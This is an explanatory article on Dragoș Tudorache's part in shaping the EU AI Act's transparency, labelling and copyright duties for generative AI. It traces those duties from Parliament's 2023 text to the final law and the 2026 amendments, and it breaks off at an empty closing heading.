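# Dragoș Tudorache on transparency, labelling and copyright for generative AI in the EU AI Act

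## Why did Tudorache come to propose special rules for generative AI?

Dragoș Tudorache is a Romanian liberal politician who, with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In spring 2023 they added duties for generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video). Companies would have to disclose that content was generated by AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Two months earlier, Tudorache had expected the law to leave generative AI mostly unregulated.

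Tudorache became a judge in Romania in 1997. He later ran legal departments for international missions in Kosovo and worked as an official of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Between 2015 and 2017 he held several posts in the Romanian government, including minister of communications and minister of the interior, and he entered the European Parliament in 2019, according to the biography accompanying the podcast interview *Dragos Tudorache*. In 2022 he told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that his interest in AI began when he was interior minister and read an article about how the technology would change government (*The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*). In Parliament he pushed for a special committee on AI, chaired it, and then put himself forward as rapporteur for the AI Act. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's position on a bill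 and negotiates it. He and Benifei were co-rapporteurs.

### The draft law and the copyright rule

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorts AI by the risk of each use, and Tudorache described it to CSIS as a pyramid. The top layer contains uses that the law bans outright, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques. The next layer contains high-risk uses, which are legal, but the company must document the system, enter it in an EU database and explain to users how it works. A smaller layer contains applications such as deepfakes, which need only some transparency. The rest, which he put at 80 to 90 percent of all AI, is unregulated.

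Generative AI was hard to place in the pyramid because a system's place depends on its purpose, and the model behind a chatbot has no single purpose. Researchers at Stanford University had named such systems "foundation models", and Parliament adopted the term in 2023. Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). One foundation model can support thousands of applications, only some of which are harmless.

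Everything in this chronology concerns Parliament's opening position, not the final law. After the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each work out their own version. In Parliament, the rapporteurs negotiate with the other political groups, the responsible committees vote, and then the full chamber votes. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiate the final text behind closed doors, in what Brussels calls a trilogue.

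Training a model normally involves copying works, which normally requires the consent of the rightsholder, the person or company that owns the copyright. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive had already created an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone, including a company, may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving the right, and for works on the open web the directive mentions machine-readable means of doing so. The developer then needs the rightsholder's permission again.

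So the default favours the developer, since a rightsholder who stays silent has in effect allowed the copying. Lawyers have disputed how far the 2019 rule covers the training of generative models. Even where it does, a novelist who has opted out cannot easily tell whether a developer respected her choice unless the developer discloses what it trained the model on.

### Tudorache's position before ChatGPT

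Tudorache had already proposed rules for AI-written text before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In April of that year, he and his co-rapporteur submitted their draft report to the European Parliament. One amendment placed on the high-risk list any AI that writes complex text, such as news articles, novels and scientific papers, which "would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated". In their explanatory statement, they cited the "potential for deception" and called such systems "AI authors". They also rejected any advance exemption for general-purpose AI, the broader term then used for systems with many possible uses.

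However, keeping general-purpose AI within the law's scope did not mean putting duties on its developers. The advocacy group Open Future noted in *IMCO-LIBE draft report* that the draft contained no amendments on general-purpose AI. When the committees debated the draft on 11 May 2022, Tudorache assured vendors of such systems that they "need not worry" and would carry no "regulatory burden", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. He told CSIS that someone who only writes code that another firm will later train and put to a particular use is "regulation free", because they have no product on the market and cause no effects. In his view, liability moves to whoever gives the system a risky purpose.

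Tudorache also narrowed the entry on AI authors. A later amendment in his name, reproduced in the newsletter article *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, exempted systems used only for text that undergoes human review and for which a person or organisation in the EU takes editorial responsibility. The article argued that the entry would not have covered ChatGPT at all, because its users know they are reading a machine's output and decide for themselves what to do with it. That seems right for the chatbot as people then used it, but less so for software that publishes generated text automatically.

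The December 2023 Deccan Herald feature *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* credits Tudorache with having argued before ChatGPT's release that the law must cover the new models. The 2022 record supports this on scope but is evidence against it on who carries the duties, which is where his position changed most in 2023. The amendment on AI authors was also about misleading readers and did not cover the books and articles a model had learned from.

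### February to April 2023

Parliament's negotiators already had more than 3,000 amendments to work through when ChatGPT appeared. On 6 February 2023 the co-rapporteurs circulated a compromise that kept AI-generated text on the high-risk list if it could be mistaken for human writing, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*. A week later a five-hour meeting ended without agreement on the bill, as Inquirer's *As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules* (2023) reported.

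That same month Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. He called it "another discussion", one he did not expect this text to deal with, and added that he was "more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator". *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters reconstruction by Coulter and Mukherjee, reports these remarks and gives the fullest account of these weeks. The remarks do not fit easily with the compromise of 6 February. Tudorache most likely saw the high-risk entry as a rule against one kind of deception and did not yet intend to regulate the models themselves.

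The high-risk label then met opposition. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, objected that it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", as quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 67 registered meetings on AI between lobbyists and members of Parliament in March 2023, more than in any other month of its data for that year. In the following months, Parliament dropped the idea of high-risk rules for all general-purpose AI and turned to separate, lighter duties for foundation models. The group concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked.

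Lobbying by technology companies may well have influenced the decision about the label. But the group concedes that little information exists about what lobbyists told most members, and the timing alone is weak evidence because the label also had critics inside Parliament, such as Voss. Such lobbying is a poor explanation for the copyright duty, since Google and Microsoft later asked governments to delete it. The pressure for that duty came from the creative industry, which had insisted on copyright protection during the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

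On 17 April, the dozen members drafting the law published an open letter calling for a world summit on advanced AI. The same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies with generative AI systems disclose any copyrighted material used to train them. Coulter and Mukherjee attributed this to four people who were at the meetings and asked for anonymity. Those people said the idea won support across party lines.

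Voss wanted to go further and require developers to ask rightsholders for permission before using their data. The negotiators rejected this as too restrictive and said it could hobble the emerging industry. Disclosure leaves the text and data mining exception unchanged and lets rightsholders learn how their work was used. A permission rule would have reversed the default, so that developers could use only data whose owners had agreed. A developer training on billions of web pages would have had to find and ask an enormous number of owners. Voss's position is a little surprising, because he had warned for a year against burdening AI with rules. He would return to the copyright question long after the Act was law. The Reuters account does not attribute the objection to any named member, so it is unclear from that account whether Tudorache himself argued against Voss or went along with the majority.

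Settling the details took longer than planned. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reports that a political meeting on 19 April, meant to confirm a deal, became a technical discussion of foundation models, and that a revised text circulated the next day. The committees postponed their vote from 26 April to 11 May, a delay that Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributes to the new systems. The groups reached agreement on 27 April, within 11 days of the co-rapporteurs' proposal. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the one significant late change required generative models to comply by design with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

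Tudorache told Reuters the next day that he was "positively surprised on how we converged rather easily" on the text for these models, and took this as a sign of a shared understanding of how to regulate them. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who took part in the negotiations, said there had been calls inside and outside Parliament to ban ChatGPT or classify it as high-risk, and that the compromise set requirements for transparency and quality instead. Her account helps to explain why members agreed so quickly. Those who wanted strict rules got duties aimed directly at the makers of models, while those who feared overregulation got rid of the high-risk label, which until recently had been in the co-rapporteurs' own drafts.

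### The reasons Tudorache gave, and the votes

Tudorache gave his most direct explanations in the two weeks after the deal. On 4 May, in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023), he predicted that national governments would also have to reopen the subject because "the reality has changed since the fall". A few days later he told the Associated Press that ChatGPT "kind of boom, exploded" and that this had removed any remaining doubt about the need for rules. In the same interview, carried in The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe's first AI rules*, he gave his clearest reason for the copyright duty. Developers would have to "make a significant effort to document the copyrighted material" used in training, which, in the agency's paraphrase, would pave the way for artists, writers and other creators to seek redress.

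The reasoning is coherent. A creator can hardly bring a claim if she does not know that a company used her work, and documentation would let her find out. But this helps only if she has a claim to bring. Under the text and data mining exception, that depends on whether she had opted out and whether the developer had lawful access, and Tudorache discussed neither in his comment to the agency.

On 11 May 2023 the two lead committees approved the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Before the vote Tudorache called the package "a delicate deal" that gave something to everyone, according to Insurance Journal's *Legislation to Govern AI Takes Another Step in Europe*. This can be consistent with his surprise at the easy convergence two weeks earlier, because the delicate part was facial recognition in public spaces, which the centre-right contested until the final vote. Generative AI caused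 comparatively little dispute. His statement in the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, *AI Act*, covered innovation, fundamental rights and governance, but did not mention generative AI or copyright.

The full chamber debated the bill in Strasbourg on 13 June. The European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023), the Irish-language page for the debate, is the verbatim record. Tudorache built his opening speech around the question he said he had heard most often in four years, whether this was the right time to regulate AI. He said it was, because AI's impact was profound, hoping for companies to regulate themselves would not protect citizens, and Parliament had prepared seriously. He discussed the definition of AI, the test environments for start-ups, the enforcement structure and the bans on surveillance, and turned to generative AI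 last.

"What took me by surprise and by storm is generative AI," Tudorache said, referring to systems built on powerful foundation models. His surprise is consistent with his February interview, but less so with the 2022 draft, which already anticipated AI authors. He wanted rules on the models themselves because of their reach. Millions of smaller companies and hundreds of millions of individuals might use them, so he said they had to be safe, while the technology should still be able to flourish. This was a marked change from the view he gave in Washington, that the maker of a system without a specific purpose would stay free of regulation. He probably cited the numbers because, when one model feeds a very large number of products, checking only the firms at the end of the chain leaves each of them to deal separately with any fault in the model, though he did not spell this argument out.

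He named two sets of duties: "obligations of diligence for content generated by these models" and transparency "regarding copyrighted material used in their training". He seemed proudest of the "overwhelming consensus" behind them. He did not mention labelling, the duty to tell people that a machine made what they are reading or watching. That omission probably means little, since Benifei had spoken about watermarking minutes before and Tudorache had promised to try not to repeat him.

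In the debate, Tudorache gave a reason for regulating foundation models but none for the copyright duty in particular. He did not repeat the point about redress, and he did not mention artists or writers, the opt-out, licences or payment. Voss did not mention copyright either, and instead asked for relief for small companies. In his closing speech, Tudorache said "a powerful chatbot" had alerted the world's leaders, then turned to international cooperation and retraining workers.

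Parliament adopted its position the next day by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the first trilogue began that evening. The position Tudorache took into it included a duty that would let rightsholders learn afterwards that their works had been used. He had not explained in either speech why developers should not have to ask rightsholders for permission first.

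## What would Parliament's three duties have required?

Parliament's text of 14 June 2023, later published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), put the three duties for generative AI in one paragraph, Article 28b(4). The paragraph applied to companies that supply a foundation model for systems built specifically to generate content such as complex text, images, audio or video, and to companies that specialise an existing foundation model into such a system. It would therefore have bound OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a start-up that retrained someone else's model to write advertisements, but not a newspaper that only used the finished tool. The article did not define how much adaptation counts as specialising a model, which would have mattered to the many small firms that make minor changes to a large one.

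A company would have had to comply before putting the model on the market, even if it gave the model away under an open-source licence. The three duties would have been in addition to those for every foundation model, such as reducing foreseeable risks and checking data sources for bias. The company would also have needed a quality management system to document its compliance with the whole article.

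National supervisory authorities would have enforced these duties. They could have fined a company up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, so the percentage would have set the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. An authority could also have demanded access to training datasets, if it gave reasons and the data were strictly necessary for its request. Breaches of some duties would have been much easier to prove than breaches of others.

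### Disclosure

The disclosure duty was a single line requiring providers to comply with Article 52(1). This rule was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and Parliament expanded it. Providers had to design any system meant to interact with people so that people learned they were dealing with AI no later than their first use. Where relevant, the notice also had to cover which functions used AI, whether a human oversaw them, and how a person could object. The duty did not apply where the use of AI was obvious from the circumstances.

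A breach would have been easy to show, because anyone could open the chatbot and look for the notice. A company could still have argued that its users obviously knew, and that argument might well have succeeded for a product as famous as ChatGPT.

However, Article 52(1) covered conversations with the system, not the content it produced. A student who handed in an essay written by a chatbot would have seen the notice, but the teacher would not. Article 52(3) contained the rule on labelling content, but Article 28b(4) did not refer to it. That rule bound the person using the system, not the provider, and covered only deepfakes. Parliament defined these as content that falsely appears authentic and depicts people saying or doing things they never said or did, without their consent. The Commission's original definition had also included objects, places and events. A fake photograph of the Eiffel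 Tower on fire, with nobody in it, would have needed a label under the Commission's wording but apparently not under Parliament's.

So the usual summary of the duty, that companies must disclose that content is AI-generated, was broader than the article. It was closer to recital 60g, in the law's preamble, under which generative models should be transparent that AI, not a human, produced the content. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves impose duties.

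Benifei seems to have noticed the gap. In the June debate, he listed watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI output so that it can be identified later, among the key points of Parliament's position. Speaking in Italian, he said that Article 52 in effect already provided for watermarking, but that he thought the trilogue would have to specify it more clearly, according to the European Parliament's French-language debate page, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, asked in the same debate for a digital mark on generated images, videos and texts, and called this central to users' trust.

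Benifei was right that the wording needed work, but "in effect already" was an overstatement. Article 52 did not require providers to put a machine-readable signal in their output. Its closest requirement was a visible label on deepfakes, which the user had to add.

### Safeguards against illegal content

Article 28b(4)(b) required companies to train their models, and where applicable design and develop them, with "adequate safeguards against the generation of content in breach of Union law". The draft that leaked before the committee vote had mentioned only design and development. The addition of training suggests that a filter attached to a finished model might not always have been enough. The leaked draft had also required model makers to help firms building on their models put safeguards in place, but the adopted paragraph dropped this requirement.

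The safeguards had to match the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning roughly the best practice recognised in the field at the time. One illegal answer from a chatbot would not have proved a breach, because the standard was one of effort and no known method prevents every such answer. An authority would have had to compare the company's precautions with what competent developers were doing, using the company's own documentation and probably outside experts. Because best practice changes, precautions that met the standard in 2023 could have fallen short two years later. The law firm Freshfields, in *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), found it unclear what level of diligence the word "adequate" demanded, especially for copyright.

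Copyright comes into this duty because a model's output can itself infringe. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, explained how in Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, written in spring 2023 about the leaked draft. In rare cases, a model memorises a work and reproduces it. Output that merely resembles a work in the training data may be more common, and under many national laws substantial similarity is enough for infringement. Quintais expected developers to respond with filters, and noted that some tools already seemed to have them. He showed how ChatGPT and two image generators responded to a request for an exact copy of Mickey Mouse, and found that such filters worked with varying success.

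He was concerned that filters would also block lawful uses, such as parody, quotation and criticism. The 2019 copyright directive protects these uses when online platforms filter what their users upload, but those rules probably do not apply directly to the makers of AI models. He wanted the AI Act to mention them expressly. Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing creative work, raised the same objection in *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act*, published on the day of the June vote. It feared a "backdoor expansion of copyright law". The clause did require respect for freedom of expression, so a court would have had some basis for protecting parody. But a developer would still have had good reason to block more than the law required, because it faced a fine for filtering too little and none for filtering too much.

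### The copyright summary

The copyright duty changed in the weeks before the committee vote. The leaked draft required companies to document and publish "a summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. The version that the committees approved on 11 May required "a sufficiently detailed summary", and the June text kept this wording. Both Freshfields and Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, quoted the May wording at the time.

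A company might have satisfied the earlier wording with one sentence about text from the public internet. The later wording gave an authority grounds to reject such a sentence, but Article 28b did not specify what purpose the detail had to be sufficient for. If the purpose was redress for creators, the reason Tudorache gave the Associated Press, the summary needed enough detail for a novelist to work out whether her book was in the data. If the purpose was only to inform the public, much less detail would have been enough. The text directed the Commission to write guidelines on Article 28b, which would probably have settled the question.

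The leaked draft, the committee text and the June text all asked for a summary of the copyrighted material, which would leave things out. Many readers at the time believed that the law required a complete list. On 27 April, Reuters' *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (2023) reported that companies would have to "disclose any copyrighted material" used to develop their systems, and Reuters used almost the same phrase a month later. Taken literally, this means every book, photograph and article. Tudorache's own description, that developers must "make a significant effort to document" the material, was also looser than the press version. The mistake is understandable, since Freshfields' introduction described the duty as Reuters did before quoting the actual clause.

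The clause applied "without prejudice" to copyright law, so publishing a summary would not have changed whether the copying was lawful. The summary would also have come too late to keep a work out of the model it described. A novelist who found her book in the summary could have opted out of future training, but any claim about the existing model would still have depended on the text and data mining exception.

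A missing summary would have been an obvious breach, but an incomplete one would have been much harder to detect, because outsiders could not compare it with the data and would have depended on an authority asking to see the datasets. Parliament's text gave individuals a right to complain to the authority about an AI system "relating to him or her". It is unclear whether that covered a novelist whose book a company had used in training. Publishers and record companies would not have had the right, because the text gave it only to natural persons and groups of them.

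### Could developers have complied?

Quintais argued that the copyright duty, as worded in the leaked draft, would be impossible to meet if it required an itemised list. Copyright protects almost anything with a little originality, including a large share of the photographs, blog posts and forum comments on the web. Protection doesn't require registration, so developers have no register to check their data against. Ownership can also differ between countries, and the available ownership data are poor. He blamed Parliament's haste in adding the clause without an impact assessment.

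The argument is convincing against a list but much less so against a summary, which is what the clause required. It still holds in part, because even a summary of protected data seems to require the developer to separate protected from unprotected material, and Freshfields pointed out that this is a matter for legal analysis and sometimes for a court. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, made the same criticism in *An AI Christmas Miracle* (2023). A developer could have avoided most of the sorting by describing all of its data, protected or not. Parliament's text already required something similar elsewhere, because every provider of a foundation model had to describe its data sources in a public EU database.

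Critics proposed other wordings. Quintais suggested requiring companies to make good-faith or best efforts to document and explain how they deal with copyrighted training data. Companies could have met this duty, but the novelist would have learned about their general practices and not necessarily about her book. Quintais also thought access to the datasets themselves would be the most useful form of transparency, because rightsholders could then exercise their opt-outs.

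Creative Commons wanted companies to name the datasets they had used, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rightsholders could then search those datasets for their works. There was some evidence that this could work. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a public dataset, and the company Spawning offered a website where artists could opt out of training for the next version. According to Spawning's figures, cited by Quintais, the tool had removed more than a billion artworks from the training set by late April 2023. But an artist can learn almost nothing from the name of a private dataset. For private datasets, COMMUNIA suggested conditional access through a data trust, an independent body that would hold the data and allow checks on whether the developer had complied with the law.

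COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (October 2023), issued jointly with Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe, rejected any duty to list every item. The three groups asked for lighter duties for small and non-commercial developers, and wanted an independent body such as the planned AI Office to work out the procedure. Two weeks later COMMUNIA proposed replacing the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary". Developers would instead explain their copyright policy in detail and list the websites and other sources of their data, along with the machine-readable opt-out signals they had obeyed.

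This was probably the best of the alternatives. A novelist who knew that a developer had copied a certain website and ignored the signal she used there would have most of what she needed for a complaint. An authority could also check a list of sources more easily than it could judge whether a summary was detailed enough. But works circulate in copies, so a list of websites would not help her much if the developer had taken her book from a site she had never heard of.

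Authors' societies, which collect royalties for writers, composers and other creators, supported the copyright duty. Their European association, GESAC, welcomed the committee vote on 11 May. It quoted its general manager, Véronique Desbrosses, as saying that transparency was key for creators "to see if their protected works are used without authorisation", and that scraping works "without consent and remuneration" to build a competing market would be devastating. The duty provided for neither consent nor payment. It would have helped creators check whether developers respected their opt-outs, which was one of the creative industry's complaints about the 2019 rules, but it would not have directly addressed another complaint, the lack of fair remuneration.

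### Industry's objection and Tudorache's reply

Developers had commercial reasons to resist. Freshfields warned that the summary could expose trade secrets and increase the risk of lawsuits, and that AI development might slow if companies had less material to use.

The most prominent complaint came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in London on 24 May 2023 that the draft AI Act "would be over-regulating" and that he had heard it would "get pulled back". He threatened that OpenAI might leave the EU. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023) reported these remarks and Tudorache's response. Tudorache said he did not "see any dilution happening anytime soon" and invited Altman to Parliament to explain his concerns. He said the provisions on generative tools were mainly about transparency, which made an AI and the company behind it trustworthy,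 and that he did not "see a reason why any company would shy away from transparency".

Altman's quoted remarks were about the whole draft, not the copyright duty in particular. In his answer, Tudorache described the disclosure and copyright duties well enough, but he left out the safeguards against illegal content and the wider duties on risk, data and safety that Article 28b placed on the same companies. The claim that no company had a reason to avoid transparency is also hard to accept. Earlier that month Tudorache had defended the copyright duty as a step towards redress for creators, and a company that expects creators to seek redress has a reason not to publish what material it used.

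## What became of the three duties in the final law?

On 23 October 2023, the day before another trilogue, Tudorache told Euronews that he expected Parliament's rules for foundation models to survive the negotiations: "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears" (Fleming-Jones, *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). He expected the negotiators to refine which models the rules covered and said they were still looking for technical criteria. He said any definition would include ChatGPT because it was "at the top of the food chain". He thought one more meeting, in mid-November, could bring a final agreement.

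In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models, and for some weeks the rules could well have been dropped. The agreement reached on 8 December kept binding rules but left out the general duty to build in safeguards against illegal content.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Every provider of such a model has the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have the duties in Article 55. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

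So Tudorache was right that the rules would survive and partly right about their scope. A technical criterion identifies the most powerful models, but only for the extra duties. The copyright duties also apply to much smaller models. Commission guidelines later suggested 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for the most powerful models, as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

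| Duty in Parliament's 2023 text | Final law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Article 50: notice to users, machine-readable marking by providers, visible labels on deepfakes and some texts | Applies since 2 August; marking by older systems since 2 December |
| Safeguards against illegal content | No general duty; Article 55 covers systemic risks only | Ban since 2 December on certain systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
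| Summary of copyrighted training data | Article 53(1)(c): copyright policy. Article 53(1)(d): summary of all training content | Commission can fine since 2 August; models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

### Marking and labelling

Parliament's disclosure duty had amounted to a notice in the chatbot. The current law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, keeps this notice in a shorter form, without the details Parliament had added. The exemption for obvious cases remains and now depends on what a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realise.

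The larger change is in Article 50(2), which requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. This closes the gap that Benifei had pointed to in the June 2023 debate. The marking has to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account its cost and the state of the art. Systems that assist with standard editing are exempt, so a spell-checker does not have to mark a letter it has corrected.

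Under the labelling duty in Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for other than personal purposes. The final definition of a deepfake again includes objects, places and events, so the fake photograph of the Eiffel Tower on fire needs a label. If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the deployer can disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work.

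Text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, the duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Tudorache had proposed a very similar exception in 2022, for the high-risk entry on AI authors. Both exceptions seem to assume that an accountable editor protects readers about as well as a label would, though the resemblance does not prove that the negotiators took theirs from him. The exception is large enough that a newspaper can publish a machine-written article about an election without telling its readers, if an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility.

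A student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot does not have to label it either. But the chatbot's provider now has to mark the text, so a teacher with a working detector can learn where it came from.

A code of practice sets out how to comply, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) summarises its commitments. Providers who sign promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, to offer a detection tool with results that ordinary people can understand, and to test both before launch. Deployers who sign promise to use an icon or label that people will notice under normal conditions. More than 180 organisations had signed by 31 July 2026, according to the European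 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Signing the code does not settle whether a company complies, as the law firm Orrick's overview *EU AI Act* (2026) notes. The Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and can impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. This arrangement comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that EU legislators adopted in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

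Text is the hardest content to mark, because plain text has no file data to store a signal in. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, will watermark text generated by its future models. This kind of watermark slightly influences the model's choice of words, and a detector then estimates how likely it is that the model was involved. It is invisible to readers and adds no hidden characters.

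Some critics argued that watermarking must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. If providers leave these texts unmarked, most social media posts and product reviews will carry no watermark, and they are among the easiest texts to produce in bulk.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, but it did not delay the chatbot notice or the labelling of deepfakes. A provider that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It is too early to say how many older systems comply.

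### Illegal content

Article 53 neither keeps nor replaces Parliament's clause on illegal content. It requires a provider to document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but it imposes no general duty to control what the model produces. Tudorache does not appear to have explained in public why the negotiators gave up the clause, even though he featured this duty prominently in his June 2023 speech.

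Part of the idea survives in Article 55. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Recital 110 gives the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content as an example of a systemic risk. So these providers may have to mitigate the risk that their models will spread illegal content on a large scale.

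But systemic risk means harm on a large scale. The European Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A chatbot answer that copies a protected song would hardly qualify, although Parliament's clause could have covered it. Article 55 also leaves out most small image generators, because they take far less computing power to train than the models it covers.

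In 2026 the legislators brought back a duty of safeguards for two kinds of content. The Omnibus expanded the Act's list of banned practices to include AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and those that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Tudorache had left Parliament in 2024. Michael McNamara, a co-rapporteur on the Omnibus from Tudorache's former political group, said he was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban, according to the European Parliament.

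A "nudification" app, whose purpose is to undress people in photographs, is illegal outright. A general image generator is illegal only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus's recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or hears about. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system to make such material.

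This is close to the standard in Parliament's 2023 clause. The ban covers only two kinds of content, but it carries a much larger maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. It also applies to the small image generators that Article 55 does not cover.

### The copyright policy and the summary

Parliament's single copyright duty became two. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for using state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect opt-outs. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. Providers who release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they must still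 meet both copyright duties.

The final law keeps Parliament's phrase "sufficiently detailed summary", but the summary now covers all training content, whether or not copyright protects it. This mostly removed the need to sort protected from unprotected content, a problem Quintais had identified.

Recital 107 also states the summary's purpose, which Parliament's article did not. The summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. That is close to the reason Tudorache gave the Associated Press in May 2023. Creators can cite this purpose, but providers can cite the limits the same recital puts on detail. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by naming the main datasets and describing the other sources in a narrative, and it should take account of trade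 secrets.

Under Recital 106, any provider that places a model on the EU market should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy, wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage from lower copyright standards elsewhere. On this reading, a company that copied books in California would have to respect European opt-outs to sell its model in Europe. But copyright law normally applies only in the country where the copying happens, and a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Article 53 refers only to a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright". A company could argue that EU copyright law never applied to its copying in California, and a court might agree.

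The copyright chapter of the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the policy into practical commitments. Signatories promise not to circumvent paywalls when they collect data from the web, and to exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers on a commercial scale. They also promise to obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which pages crawlers should not visit. They must publish information about their crawlers and automatically notify affected rightsholders of updates, as Uuk reports. Each signatory also designates a contact point for rightsholders' complaints.

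Signatories also commit to technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training content. On copyright, this commitment comes closest to Parliament's duty on illegal content, but it binds only companies that sign. According to the blogger Maynard, xAI, the developer of Grok, states in its training summary that it honours opt-out signals directly instead of through the code.

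### What the template requires

Providers must use the template, which the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the types of content and their size within broad ranges. The second lists the sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. The provider must list large public datasets but can describe private ones in less detail. The third covers how the provider processed the data, including how it removed illegal content. This last item concerns what went into the model and only requires the provider to report what it did, though it resembles Parliament's duty on illegal content.

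The template does not require providers to name individual works, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out. For scraped material, the provider must name its crawlers, give the period of collection, describe the content, and list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large company scraped 20 million domains, it would have to list two million of them, while a small one would list 1,000. Providers rank domains by how much content they took from each, so they probably would not have to list a novelist's personal website.

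Two weeks after publication, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether the 10 percent applied to each type of content or to everything together, and how providers should account for size. Video files are so much larger than text that a single ranking by file size could fill the top 10 percent with video sites and exclude most text publishers.

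### What companies have published

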